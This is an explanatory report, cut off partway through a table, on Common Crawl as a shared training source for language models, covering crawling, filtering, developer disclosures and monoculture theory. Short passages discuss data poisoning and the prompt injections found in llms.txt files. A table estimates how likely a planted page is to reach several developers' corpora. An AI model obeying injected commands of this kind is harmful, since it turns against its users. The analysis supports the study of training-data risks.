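# Consequences of most language models sharing a single web archive

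## Common Crawl and the claims made about its influence

Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages that a small American nonprofit of the same name has built up since 2008. About once a month, the organisation publishes a new snapshot gathered by its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds there. For years the archive served mostly academic researchers. Then developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to use it because they needed enormous quantities of text and few could gather it alone. Many competing developers have since trained models on its pages. Researchers disagree about whether this common source makes the models alike, and whether it lets a person who puts a page on the web reach many of them at once.

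### A sample of the web

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only search engines then had. Its *About* page puts the archive at more than 10 petabytes and the staff at about 18, and names the Elbaz family's foundation as the main funder. The snapshot described in *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) holds 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, all fetched within two weeks. The crawler had never before visited 830.1 million (38 per cent) of those pages.

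The people who run Common Crawl reject journalists' and consultants' description of it as a copy of the internet. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation study, Stefan Baack (2024) asked the main crawl engineer how much of the web the archive covers, and the engineer called the share "very, very small". When a user put the same question to the archive's mailing list (Allison, 2025, *CC as % of the web?*), Henry Thompson, who has published on methods for studying the web through Common Crawl, replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Websites can generate new pages without end, so the web has no fixed size against which to measure the archive.

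The selection also follows a rule, which skews the sample. The operators score each domain by its harmonic centrality, a sum over all other domains that gives more weight to those fewer links away. A domain with a higher score is more likely to enter a snapshot, and the crawler takes more of its pages. Wikipedia therefore appears in every snapshot, though never in full. The operators then adjust the scores to favour addresses that are new or that the crawler has not fetched for a while. According to Common Crawl (2026), the crawler also returns less and less often to pages that seldom change.

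Common Crawl also lacks pages that its crawler is not allowed to visit or cannot reach. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners use to tell crawlers where they may go, and Facebook and the *New York Times* use it to block Common Crawl from most of their pages. Paywalls and logins block more. The crawler runs on machines in the United States, so multilingual sites often serve it their English version.

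### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

Suppose that a popular local history site wrongly gives 1832 instead of 1836 as the year a canal opened, and that several hundred travel, quiz and genealogy sites have copied the sentence.

The crawler fetches the page because many domains link to the history site, and it also fetches some of the copies. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work for Common Crawl, point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl stores the page's raw code in one file and its plain text in another, and it does not alter the raw files afterwards. If the historian corrects the date next spring, the older snapshots will still say 1832. Developers usually combine the newest snapshot with others that go back years.

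A developer then filters the raw pages to make them fit for training. Software extracts the running text and discards menus and buttons. The choice of extraction program affects which pages survive. Researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington applied identical filters to the output of three common programs and found that only 39 per cent of the surviving pages came through with more than one of them, according to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*. Further filters select a language, drop pages with words from a blocklist, keep pages that resemble some trusted text such as Wikipedia, and delete duplicates. None of these steps checks whether a page's claims are true. Deleting duplicates may reduce hundreds of identical copies to one, but it can miss a reworded copy.

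The remaining text is usually mixed with books, scientific papers and a full Wikipedia to form the pretraining corpus. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in this text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. A model trained often enough on "the canal opened in 1832" will tend to continue "the canal opened in" with "1832". This stage produces a base model, which can continue any text a user gives it but does not reliably follow instructions.

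Post-training turns the model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rank the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. This changes the tone and layout of its answers and how readily it refuses, but it probably doesn't change what the model says about the canal, since nobody is likely to have written a sample answer about it.

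Finally, many assistants use retrieval, which can bypass everything described above. The assistant searches the web while it answers and reads the pages it finds. It may find the corrected page or one of the stale copies. If it then answers "1832", the mistake came from the current web, and the training data may have played no part. Anyone who compares two chatbots without accounting for retrieval can easily attribute a shared answer to shared training data when it came from a shared search result.

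Two developers can share material at more than one of these stages. Baack found that most developers in his review had not filtered the archive themselves but had used an already filtered version, most often Google's C4 or Pile-CC, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI. Developers who use the same filtered version share both the archive and the decisions about which pages to discard.

### Four claims

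The most thoroughly documented claim is that models trained on Common Crawl share the same knowledge and the same gaps. Baack is its best-known source. He reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023, found that at least 30 had used some filtered version of the archive, and interviewed its director and its main engineer. He treats the archive as infrastructure, meaning that the choices built into it carry over to whatever others build on it. Communities that few sites link to will be scarce in the archive, and he reasons that they will therefore be scarce in the models. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, his conference paper of the same year, also warns against relying on a handful of default filtered versions.

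Baack documents the gaps in the archive well, but he infers their effect on the models. He did not compare the answers of any two models or interview the people who build them. He does cite testimony from one group of builders, BigScience, an international research project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022. BigScience put a filtered version of Common Crawl into its corpus partly because its members feared that, without one, nobody could fairly compare their model with earlier ones.

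One reason for doubt is a 2025 conference paper, cited by Common Crawl, in which a model trained without sites that bar crawlers had almost as much general knowledge as one trained with them. Common Crawl has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible, because general knowledge missing from one page is nearly always available on another. If so, any shared blind spots should be in subjects that few pages cover.

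A narrower claim is that models trained on the same old snapshots might be out of date on the same subjects by similar amounts. Developers usually state a cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. The effective cutoff, the date that the model's knowledge of a subject best matches, can be earlier because old snapshots contain old copies of pages. Baack does not make this claim, but he describes the practice that would cause the shared lag, in which developers add recent snapshots to older ones.

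Another claim is that models write in similar styles, and produce the same ideas when a user leaves the choice open, because they were trained on the same prose. Of the four claims, this one is the least closely connected to the archive, because post-training comes later and directly affects style.

The fourth claim is that anyone who gets a text into the archive places it, in principle, in front of every developer who uses the archive. In blog posts for marketers, Common Crawl has urged businesses to make sure that their content exists in AI training data, and has warned them that a site which blocks its crawler may vanish from AI search. Attackers can use the same route to place content that changes how a model behaves, which security researchers call data poisoning. Common Crawl's staff examined 584,107 files named llms.txt, which site owners write for language models to read, in the July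 2026 snapshot. They found that a few contained prompt injections, commands meant to hijack a model that reads them. Prompt injections mainly threaten a model that retrieves the file while it works, and their presence in a snapshot does not show whether they survive filtering or change a model in training.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the rest. Models could share an effective cutoff on some subject but write very differently, or they could share a style that did not come from the web.

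### Other reasons for models to resemble one another

Suppose that two models from different companies both say 1832. The archive is one possible cause among several.

Language models can agree without sharing a source of training data. Accurate models agree because the facts are the same for all of them. Models with quite different training can also get the same questions wrong, because some questions are hard for anyone, such as those with a tempting wrong answer.

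Developers may also have collected much of the same web content without using Common Crawl. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, as Baack notes, and these visit many of the same sites as Common Crawl.

The models are also built and trained in similar ways. Nearly all are transformers, a neural network design from 2017, and nearly all learn by predicting the next token. If that method has characteristic weaknesses, they will appear whatever text the models are trained on. Post-training also makes models more alike when companies give their raters similar instructions and reward similar answers.

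Finally, models learn from other models. A developer can do this on purpose, by training on a competitor's output, or by accident, because so much of the web now comes from chatbots. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran a detection program over them (*Methodology*, 2026). In the July 2026 snapshot, 35 per cent of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, so the figure may not hold for the rest. But Pew compares it with the result of another team, which used a different method on a different collection, the Internet Archive, and also found 35 per cent among newly published websites. Machine-written text seems to be widespread on the web, so any crawler will collect it.

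### If each developer had crawled the web for itself

That comparison suggests a way to separate the archive's influence from the web's. For any similarity between models, one can ask what would differ if Common Crawl had never existed and every developer had crawled the web itself.

A prominent history site gives the wrong year for the canal, 1832, and hundreds of other sites repeat it, so a dozen separate crawlers would all have collected the error. If two models both give that year, this is evidence that they learned from the same web, but not that sharing an archive made a difference. The same is true of a deliberate falsehood if its author spreads it widely enough.

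It is hard to say how much separate crawls would overlap in general, but a model by Paris and colleagues gives some idea. It treats a crawl as repeated draws from an urn. Each round catches a share c of the urn's contents, and a share α of the contents survives to the next round. If all domains behaved alike, the share of one snapshot's domains that reappear t rounds later would be c·αᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows. The records from 2020 to 2025 instead fit an urn with a core that the crawler catches every time, about 40 per cent of the domains, and a shell that comes and goes.

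Paris and colleagues describe the core as well-linked addresses that "any reasonable policy keeps visible". If so, private crawlers would find it too, and the archive's distinct influence would be mainly in the shell. This reading is plausible but not established, because they did not examine any developer's private crawl. They also counted domains rather than pages, and two crawlers can collect different pages from the same domain.

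Some similarities between models would be evidence of a shared source. If two models repeat the same mistake from an obscure page that few sites link to, a common archive is a serious possibility. If both reproduce a garbled sentence that exists nowhere on the live web and that only one extraction program would create, a common filtered corpus is a serious possibility too. Dates might also point to the archive, if the models' knowledge of some subject stopped where particular snapshots did.

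Claims about missing material need more care, because site owners decide which crawlers to admit. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that news publishers now block Common Crawl's crawler more than almost any other AI scraper, and the archive's public register of opt-outs includes one entry that covers more than 900 news sites. If a publisher blocks only that crawler, the gap is specific to the archive, and a developer with its own crawler or a licence could fill it. If the publisher blocks every AI crawler, developers that respect the ban would have the same gap even without the archive. A developer can also use both the archive and its own crawler, as Microsoft did for its MAI models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*. A much-linked page like the canal's could therefore have entered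 Microsoft's corpus twice.

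## What developers disclose about their use of Common Crawl

The premise that most language models share Common Crawl rests largely on Baack's count, which found that at least 30 of 47 models released between 2019 and October 2023 (64 per cent) used it. The evidence is good for those years but much thinner for the models people use now, because the developers of several leading models stopped describing their data during that period. Many of them began to release a little information again only in 2026, under a European law.

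### The count of 47 models

Baack built his list of language models from two academic surveys, both updated through 2023, which he compared with other collections. He left out image generators, multimodal models and models adapted from existing ones. He then read the research paper behind each remaining model and recorded whether its developers had used Common Crawl and, if so, which filtered version.

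Some developers had disclosed too little for him to tell whether they had used Common Crawl. He names OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as popular models whose makers gave no information about their training data. He classed such cases as "unknown", so the 17 models not among the 30 he counted as using the archive include both models built without it and models that outsiders could not classify. If any of the unknown models used the archive, the true figure for his sample is above 64 per cent.

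The count is a lower bound for those 47 models only. Surveys tend to list models that come with a research paper, and developers who publish papers may have relied on free public data more than those who don't. The count also gives every model the same weight. An obscure research model counts as much as GPT-3, and a model trained on a little of the archive counts as much as early models that, according to Baack, were sometimes trained on nothing else.

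### Two figures for GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 and later turned into the first ChatGPT, is the usual example of a model built on Common Crawl. Baack writes that more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's tokens came from the archive, while OpenAI's paper on the model puts the archive's share of the training mix at 60 per cent.

Both figures are correct. The higher one is Common Crawl's share of all the text OpenAI had collected. The lower one is its sampling weight, the share of training examples drawn from it. They differ because OpenAI deliberately drew more often from smaller sources it considered better, such as Wikipedia.

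If a source holds 80 per cent of the tokens but supplies 60 per cent of the training examples, each of its tokens appears in training 0.75 times (60/80) as often as under even sampling. The remaining 20 per cent of the tokens supply 40 per cent of the examples, so each of those appears twice as often (40/20). A sentence from the other sources therefore appeared in training at least two and a half times as often as one from the archive.

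The model learns only from the text it is trained on, so 60 per cent is the better measure of the archive's influence.

### Open corpora

Some developers publish the corpora themselves, which makes their reliance on Common Crawl plain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the archive's share at 100 per cent for two widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, and at 97 per cent of the available documents for Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its open Olmo models.

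DCLM and FineWeb draw 100 per cent of their data from Common Crawl because they were designed as better filtered versions of it. A developer who trains on FineWeb can add code, books or scientific papers from elsewhere, which lowers the archive's share of the model's training data.

The figure for Dolma 3 is a share of documents, so a short web page counts as much as a long scientific paper. If the documents from other sources are longer on average, as papers usually are, the archive's share of the tokens is below 97 per cent. The figure also leaves out sampling weights, which could lower the share further, as they did for GPT-3. Even so, the hand-picked sources supply few documents compared with the crawl. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3's documents, or more than 1,400 documents from the archive for each one from Wikipedia.

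### What the law has brought out

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who releases a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. They fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

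One field on the form requires developers to name every large public dataset they used. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, a dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data used for one modality, such as text. The portal gives Common Crawl as an example of a public dataset.

For months, hardly any developers complied. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in March, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Summaries from Google, xAI and Anthropic are all dated in the month before 2 August 2026, when the authorities could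 begin enforcing the rule.

The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, now keeps an online index of these documents called *GPAI Training Transparency*. It covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but have none. Articles from early 2026 that describe the large developers as completely silent are therefore out of date. The lab also grades the summaries, and its best marks go mostly to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

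A California law, AB 2013, has produced less. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to post documentation of their training data under 12 headings, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so on time, although the statute sets no specific penalty for noncompliance. xAI sued to challenge the law instead. But the statute requires only a "high-level summary", and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the notices from OpenAI and Anthropic as general accounts that lack details about particular datasets.

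### Closed developers that name the archive

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has a one-sentence entry for large public datasets. The entry states that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl" and names no other large public dataset. The company gives the same answer for two earlier models in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5*.

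The documents people relied on before can omit a developer's use of Common Crawl. OpenAI used the archive for GPT-5.5, but the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, mentions only information that is "publicly available on the internet", partners' data, and material from users and trainers. The same vague phrase from another company is therefore no evidence that it avoided Common Crawl.

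OpenAI does not disclose how much of the archive it used. The 3 per cent threshold is little help in estimating the amount, because it is measured against public datasets only and excludes whatever a developer crawled for itself, licensed or generated. If public datasets made up a tenth of a model's text, a dataset just over the threshold would be about 0.3 per cent of the total. The overall size does not help either, because OpenAI gives it for Astra as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges on the form.

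OpenAI also doesn't list the snapshots it took or its exact filters. It does say that when it uses public web datasets, it tries to apply the robots.txt instructions that site owners have written for GPTBot, its own crawler. This would make its selection differ from other developers'. If the history site with the wrong canal date allowed Common Crawl but blocked GPTBot, the archive would contain its page, but OpenAI should leave it out. OpenAI could still include copies of the page from other sites.

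OpenAI dates its own web collection from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either somebody else gathered the oldest material, or the dates describe something other than GPTBot's visits. The archive and a developer's "own" crawl may not be as distinct as the form's separate fields suggest.

Text from the archive can also influence a model indirectly. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with earlier models, including GPT-5.5, whose training data included Common Crawl. Astra could therefore pick up something GPT-5.5 learned from the archive, even if OpenAI had filtered out the original page.

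Anthropic appears to name the archive too. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026. According to AI Accountability Lab's evaluation notes, *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's summaries describe no individual dataset besides Common Crawl. Anthropic's other documents, like OpenAI's, are vaguer. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, refers to "public and private datasets" alongside information from the internet. Its *Model Training Notice* comes a little closer, mentioning material that "third parties have gathered and made openly available", which would fit Common Crawl but also many other collections.

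This group also includes Microsoft, with its MAI models, and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's summary for the Nemotron models lists Common Crawl material as a source of image captions.

### Closed developers that do not

Google does not say whether it trained the Gemini 3 Pro models on Common Crawl. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists only sectors in the field for large public datasets ("educational, government, legal, and research"). The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that Google used public datasets that anyone can download, but does not name them either. Google has used Common Crawl before, to build C4.

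xAI's answer is no more specific. On the form for xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company ticked "yes" to having used public datasets of text. Where it should have listed the large ones, it wrote that its primary source was material from "publicly available sources from the Internet".

A developer could legitimately name no datasets in this field if none of its public datasets exceeded the 3 per cent threshold. That is hard to believe, because it would require at least 34 public datasets of nearly equal size (33 datasets at 3 per cent each add up to only 99 per cent). It seems more likely that Google and xAI each used at least one large public dataset and chose not to name it. Common Crawl is an obvious candidate, but neither company names it in its answer.

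Open Future, a European policy group, quotes the French developer Mistral's technical documentation for Mistral Large 3 in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The quoted passage mentions "publicly-available information from the internet" but names no source. Mistral has since published an EU summary for the model. Such a summary can be more specific than earlier documents, as OpenAI's was.

Meta and DeepSeek have also published summaries, but the index gives their grades, not the datasets they name. Meta trained its first Llama model on two differently filtered versions of Common Crawl because its researchers found that the variety improved performance. That does not show that its current Muse models also use Common Crawl. The index does not list Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, under either published or missing summaries.

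| Developer | Names Common Crawl? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | EU summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Yes, according to reviewers | AI Accountability Lab's notes on Claude Opus 5 |
| Google | No; describes public datasets by sector | EU summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family |
| xAI | No; "publicly available sources" only | EU summary for Grok 4.5 |
| Mistral | Not in the quoted documentation; "publicly-available information" only | Open Future's quotation on Mistral Large 3 |
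| Meta | Not established for current models | Has published EU summaries for its Muse models |
| DeepSeek | Not established | Has published an EU summary for DeepSeek-V4 |
| Alibaba | Not established | No entry in the AI Accountability Lab's index |

### What "most models" can mean

Most of the models in Baack's sample used Common Crawl, and this is probably still true of models whose developers describe their data openly. Baack observed that almost every developer who shared such information appeared to use Common Crawl, apart from a few large companies with their own crawlers. DCLM, FineWeb and Dolma 3 are still made almost entirely from Common Crawl.

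Nobody can extend his percentage to the models of 2026 without a new count. The index has 80 summaries that could be used, but 20 are for Microsoft models, many from its small Phi family, and others are for image or video generators. If each summary counted once, Microsoft's practices would determine a quarter of the result. Counting developers of text models would be fairer, but the table shows that many of the large ones would still have to be recorded as "unknown".

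Whether most use of language models is of those from developers that train on some of Common Crawl depends on a few closed assistants. OpenAI names the archive, and Anthropic apparently does too, so the answer is yes if ChatGPT and Claude together account for more than half of use. If Google's and Meta's assistants account for more than half, the answer is unknown until those companies describe their training data more specifically.

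Either way, the count shows only that some of the archive went into a model. OpenAI could have given the same one-sentence answer whether a third of Astra's training text came from Common Crawl or a hundredth.

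## What theory predicts when models share a source

Most of the theory about shared models concerns employers rather than chatbots. It grew out of a worry about monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or strongly correlated models. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. The results apply only partly to language models trained on Common Crawl, because only one employer can hire a given candidate, but any number of chatbots can give the same correct answer.

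### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) began the formal work. It models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm from an outside vendor. The two firms' human evaluators err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either of them, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Welfare is the total true value of the two people hired.

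Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that welfare can be lower when two firms use the same algorithm than when both keep their own evaluators, even if the algorithm ranks candidates more accurately and nothing unusual happens to it. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both use the algorithm, that firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person.

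The proof requires two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must be better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because that leaves more good candidates to choose from.

When an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own evaluator, because independence is an advantage. As the algorithm improves, this firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does exactly as well as it would if it alone went back to its evaluator. But a firm with an evaluator does better when its rival also uses one, so both would gain by giving up the algorithm together. Once the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly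 prefers it whatever the other does, although both remain worse off than before it existed. Economists call this pattern Braess's paradox, which originally described a new road that slows every driver.

The losses in the examples are mostly small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing can lower welfare by about 4 per cent. In an example with three firms, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In some constructed cases the hires have negative total value, while in others sharing has no effect. With 15 candidates and one type of error, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than using an independent one of equal accuracy.

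The paradox requires firms that compete for the same people, so it has no direct counterpart among chatbots. But an independent second opinion is valuable with chatbots too. A user who checks one chatbot's date for the canal against another's learns little if both would make the same mistake.

### Sharing only a component

The two firms share a whole algorithm, while developers who use Common Crawl share some of their training text. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to this looser kind of sharing. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same components, such as training data, are more likely to all fail the same person, which they call a systemic failure.

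Inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. If two systems each fail 10 per cent of people, chance alone would make both fail the same 1 per cent. If both fail the same 3 per cent, the ratio is 3.

The researchers tested the hypothesis by training simple classifiers on German credit records, American census records and a third dataset. The classifiers in each system had different tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. They learned either from the same records or from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, but systemic failures were generally more common when the classifiers shared records. There were exceptions, and the two conditions became more alike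 as the datasets grew, because large random samples from one source are almost alike.

That convergence is a reason to doubt that the archive matters much by itself. Common Crawl is enormous, so replacing it with another large random sample of the same web would change little. Private crawls aren't random samples, though, because each crawler follows its own rules and different sites block each one. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for rare material and for sites that allow one crawler and block another.

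Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. Contrary to the prediction, image classifiers trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity photographs had more systemic failures than classifiers built on a shared model, CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers built on it from learning the quirks of the photographs. If they are right, a large common source can sometimes make errors less alike.

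### Why applicants can gain

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that job applicants do better on average under monoculture. Their model has many firms and fewer jobs than applicants, and every job is filled. All firms want the same applicants but see only a noisy score for each, while applicants differ in which firms they prefer. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

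If all firms use one shared score, anyone who passes at one firm passes at all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. With separate scores, an applicant might pass only at a firm far down their list. The same number of people go without a job either way, because the number of jobs is fixed.

The firms do worse with a shared score, though, and so do some strong applicants. When firms score separately, an applicant needs only one high score to find a job. With many firms, everyone gets many tries, so luck matters little and the best applicants are almost certain to find a job, as long as very large scoring errors are rare enough. When firms share a score, one unlucky error shuts a strong applicant out everywhere, and a weaker applicant gets the place.

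*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later paper on hiring markets, is also fairly reassuring. It derives a limit on how much welfare such a market can lose when firms follow the same advice, and finds no grave risk to the market's overall welfare. How much monoculture can reduce welfare in other models is still an open question.

Neither result is very reassuring for chatbot users. In Peng and Garg's market, the number of jobs is fixed, so when one applicant loses out, another is hired. But if every chatbot gives the wrong year for the canal, no other user gets a correct answer as a result.

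### What a shared sample leaves out

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several models trained on one dataset can be made to fail on different inputs. They study models that answer yes or no, and focus on the conjunctive error, the event that every model gets the same input wrong.

Whether models trained on the same data fail together depends on why they fail. Some errors come from unlucky random choices during training, and retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce a model that gets the input right. Under certain conditions on accuracy and stability, the chance that all the models fail shrinks exponentially with their number. Other errors occur because the data lack what a model would need, and retraining on the same data does not fix those.

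If a dialect appears on one web page in a million and a developer draws a million pages at random, the chance of drawing none in that dialect is about 37 per cent. If the sample contains none, every company that trains on it will produce a model that lacks the dialect. Reducing the chance of missing the dialect to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 million pages, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about 6.9 million. In general, the sample must grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail together. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this growth.

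Pooling samples reduces the risk that every model lacks the dialect as much as keeping them separate does. If three developers each drew their own million pages, the chance that all three missed the dialect would be about 5 per cent. If they all trained on the pooled three million pages, the chance would still be about 5 per cent, but each individual model would be less likely to lack the dialect. This is an advantage of the archive, since few developers could gather so much text themselves.

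But Common Crawl's crawler favours well-linked domains, so pages in the dialect may be scarce in every snapshot. If so, adding snapshots would help less than the calculation implies, and a crawler that prioritises domains differently might help more.

### The effective number of models

A standard formula converts correlated errors into a number of independent models. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two models. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then n models are worth

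n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. It comes from comparing variances. The average error of m independent models has 1/m of the variance of a single model's error. For n models with correlation r, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for m gives the formula.

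For five models with r = 0.2, the effective number is 5/1.8, or about 2.8. With r = 0.8, it is 5/4.2, or about 1.2, so the other four models together add only about a fifth of an independent opinion. Each added model helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 when r = 0.2 and 1.25 when r = 0.8. The same limit applies when one model rates the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), increasing the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123 for the model whose ratings were most correlated.

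These values of r are not far-fetched: Kohli measured 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2.

The formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated. If two of five models are identical and the other three are independent of them and of each other, the average correlation is 0.1 and the formula gives an effective number of about 3.6, although dropping the duplicate would leave four independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. When errors are concentrated in a small group of models, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

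### One crawl or three

Suppose that any crawl has a 50 per cent chance of fetching a planted page, and that three developers each have a filter that independently keeps the page half the time. Each developer's corpus then has a 25 per cent chance of containing the page, whether or not the three share a crawl.

| Corpora that contain the page | Three independent crawls | One shared crawl |
|---|---|---|
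| None | 42% | 56% |
| Exactly one | 42% | 19% |
| Exactly two | 14% | 19% |
| All three | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| At least one | 58% | 44% |
| Expected number | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With independent crawls, the page reaches all three corpora with probability 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent. With a shared crawl, it has to be fetched only once and then pass three filters, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5³, or 6.3 per cent. But if the shared crawl misses the page, none of the corpora will contain it. Sharing therefore doesn't raise the average harm, but it makes an attacker more likely to reach all three developers and less likely to reach at least one.

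The table also applies to a page that should be in the corpora, such as the only good description of a dialect. In that case, all three developers lack the page 56 per cent of the time instead of 42 per cent.

The effect of sharing a crawl depends heavily on how likely a crawler is to fetch a page. A crawler is almost certain to fetch a page in the well-linked core of the web, so sharing makes almost no difference for such a page. If the chance is only 10 per cent, a shared crawl makes the page 100 times as likely to reach all three corpora (1.25 per cent against 0.0125 per cent). The true difference would be smaller, because real crawlers follow many of the same links and separate crawls would not be fully independent.

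If the developers share only the crawl, the correlation between any two corpora in whether they contain the page is one third, and the three count as 1.8 independent corpora. If they also use the same filtered version, as many have done with C4, the correlation is 1, so the page reaches all three corpora a quarter of the time and none of them otherwise.

However, a model may learn nothing from a page in its corpus if it trains on that page only once.

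### What the formulas leave to measurement

This theory does not give the value of r for real language models, and measuring r requires choosing a null model, which is an assumption about how much agreement independent models would show. Researchers need this baseline to call agreement excessive, since two models can fail the same question just because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model is flexible enough to make the models look independent. They also show that the result depends on which models and questions the researcher includes.

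Even an agreed value of r would not show how much of it comes from shared data. The formula gives the same result whether models err together because of Common Crawl, the wider web, similar post-training or hard questions. The archive's contribution is the difference between the actual r and what r would be if every developer had crawled the web separately. If r among five models were 0.40, their effective number would be about 1.9. If r would have been 0.35 with separate crawls, the effective number would have been about 2.1, so the archive would have reduced it only a little. If r would have been 0.1, the effective number would have been about 3.6.

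## How much filtering changes corpora drawn from the same crawl

Two developers can start from the same Common Crawl snapshots and finish with corpora that share few pages, because each keeps only a small part of the archive and selects it differently. Both corpora will still lack every page the crawler missed, and both will probably contain any fact that hundreds of pages repeat. Filtering therefore matters most for material that appears on only a few archived pages.

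### Seven pipelines

*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the Allen Institute's open models, reports how many documents were left after each main step of the Dolma 3 pipeline. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. Rules and a language filter cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion, or one in 80 of the original documents, contributed text to the final training mix.

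Other developers choose differently at almost every step. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes five of the seven pipelines in the table below. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline for NVIDIA's corpus of the same name. Trafilatura, resiliparse and jusText are text extraction programs.

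| Corpus | Snapshots and size | Text extractor | Language and rule-based filters | Learned quality filter | Removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 only; 360 billion tokens | Common Crawl's own plain text | Drops lines without end punctuation | None | Yes; about 3% near-duplicates left |
| RefinedWeb | 5 trillion tokens | trafilatura | Rules for pages and lines; list of blocked addresses | None | Exact and near copies; about 50% removed |
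| FineWeb | 96 snapshots; 15 trillion tokens | trafilatura | Rules chosen through test runs | None | Within each snapshot |
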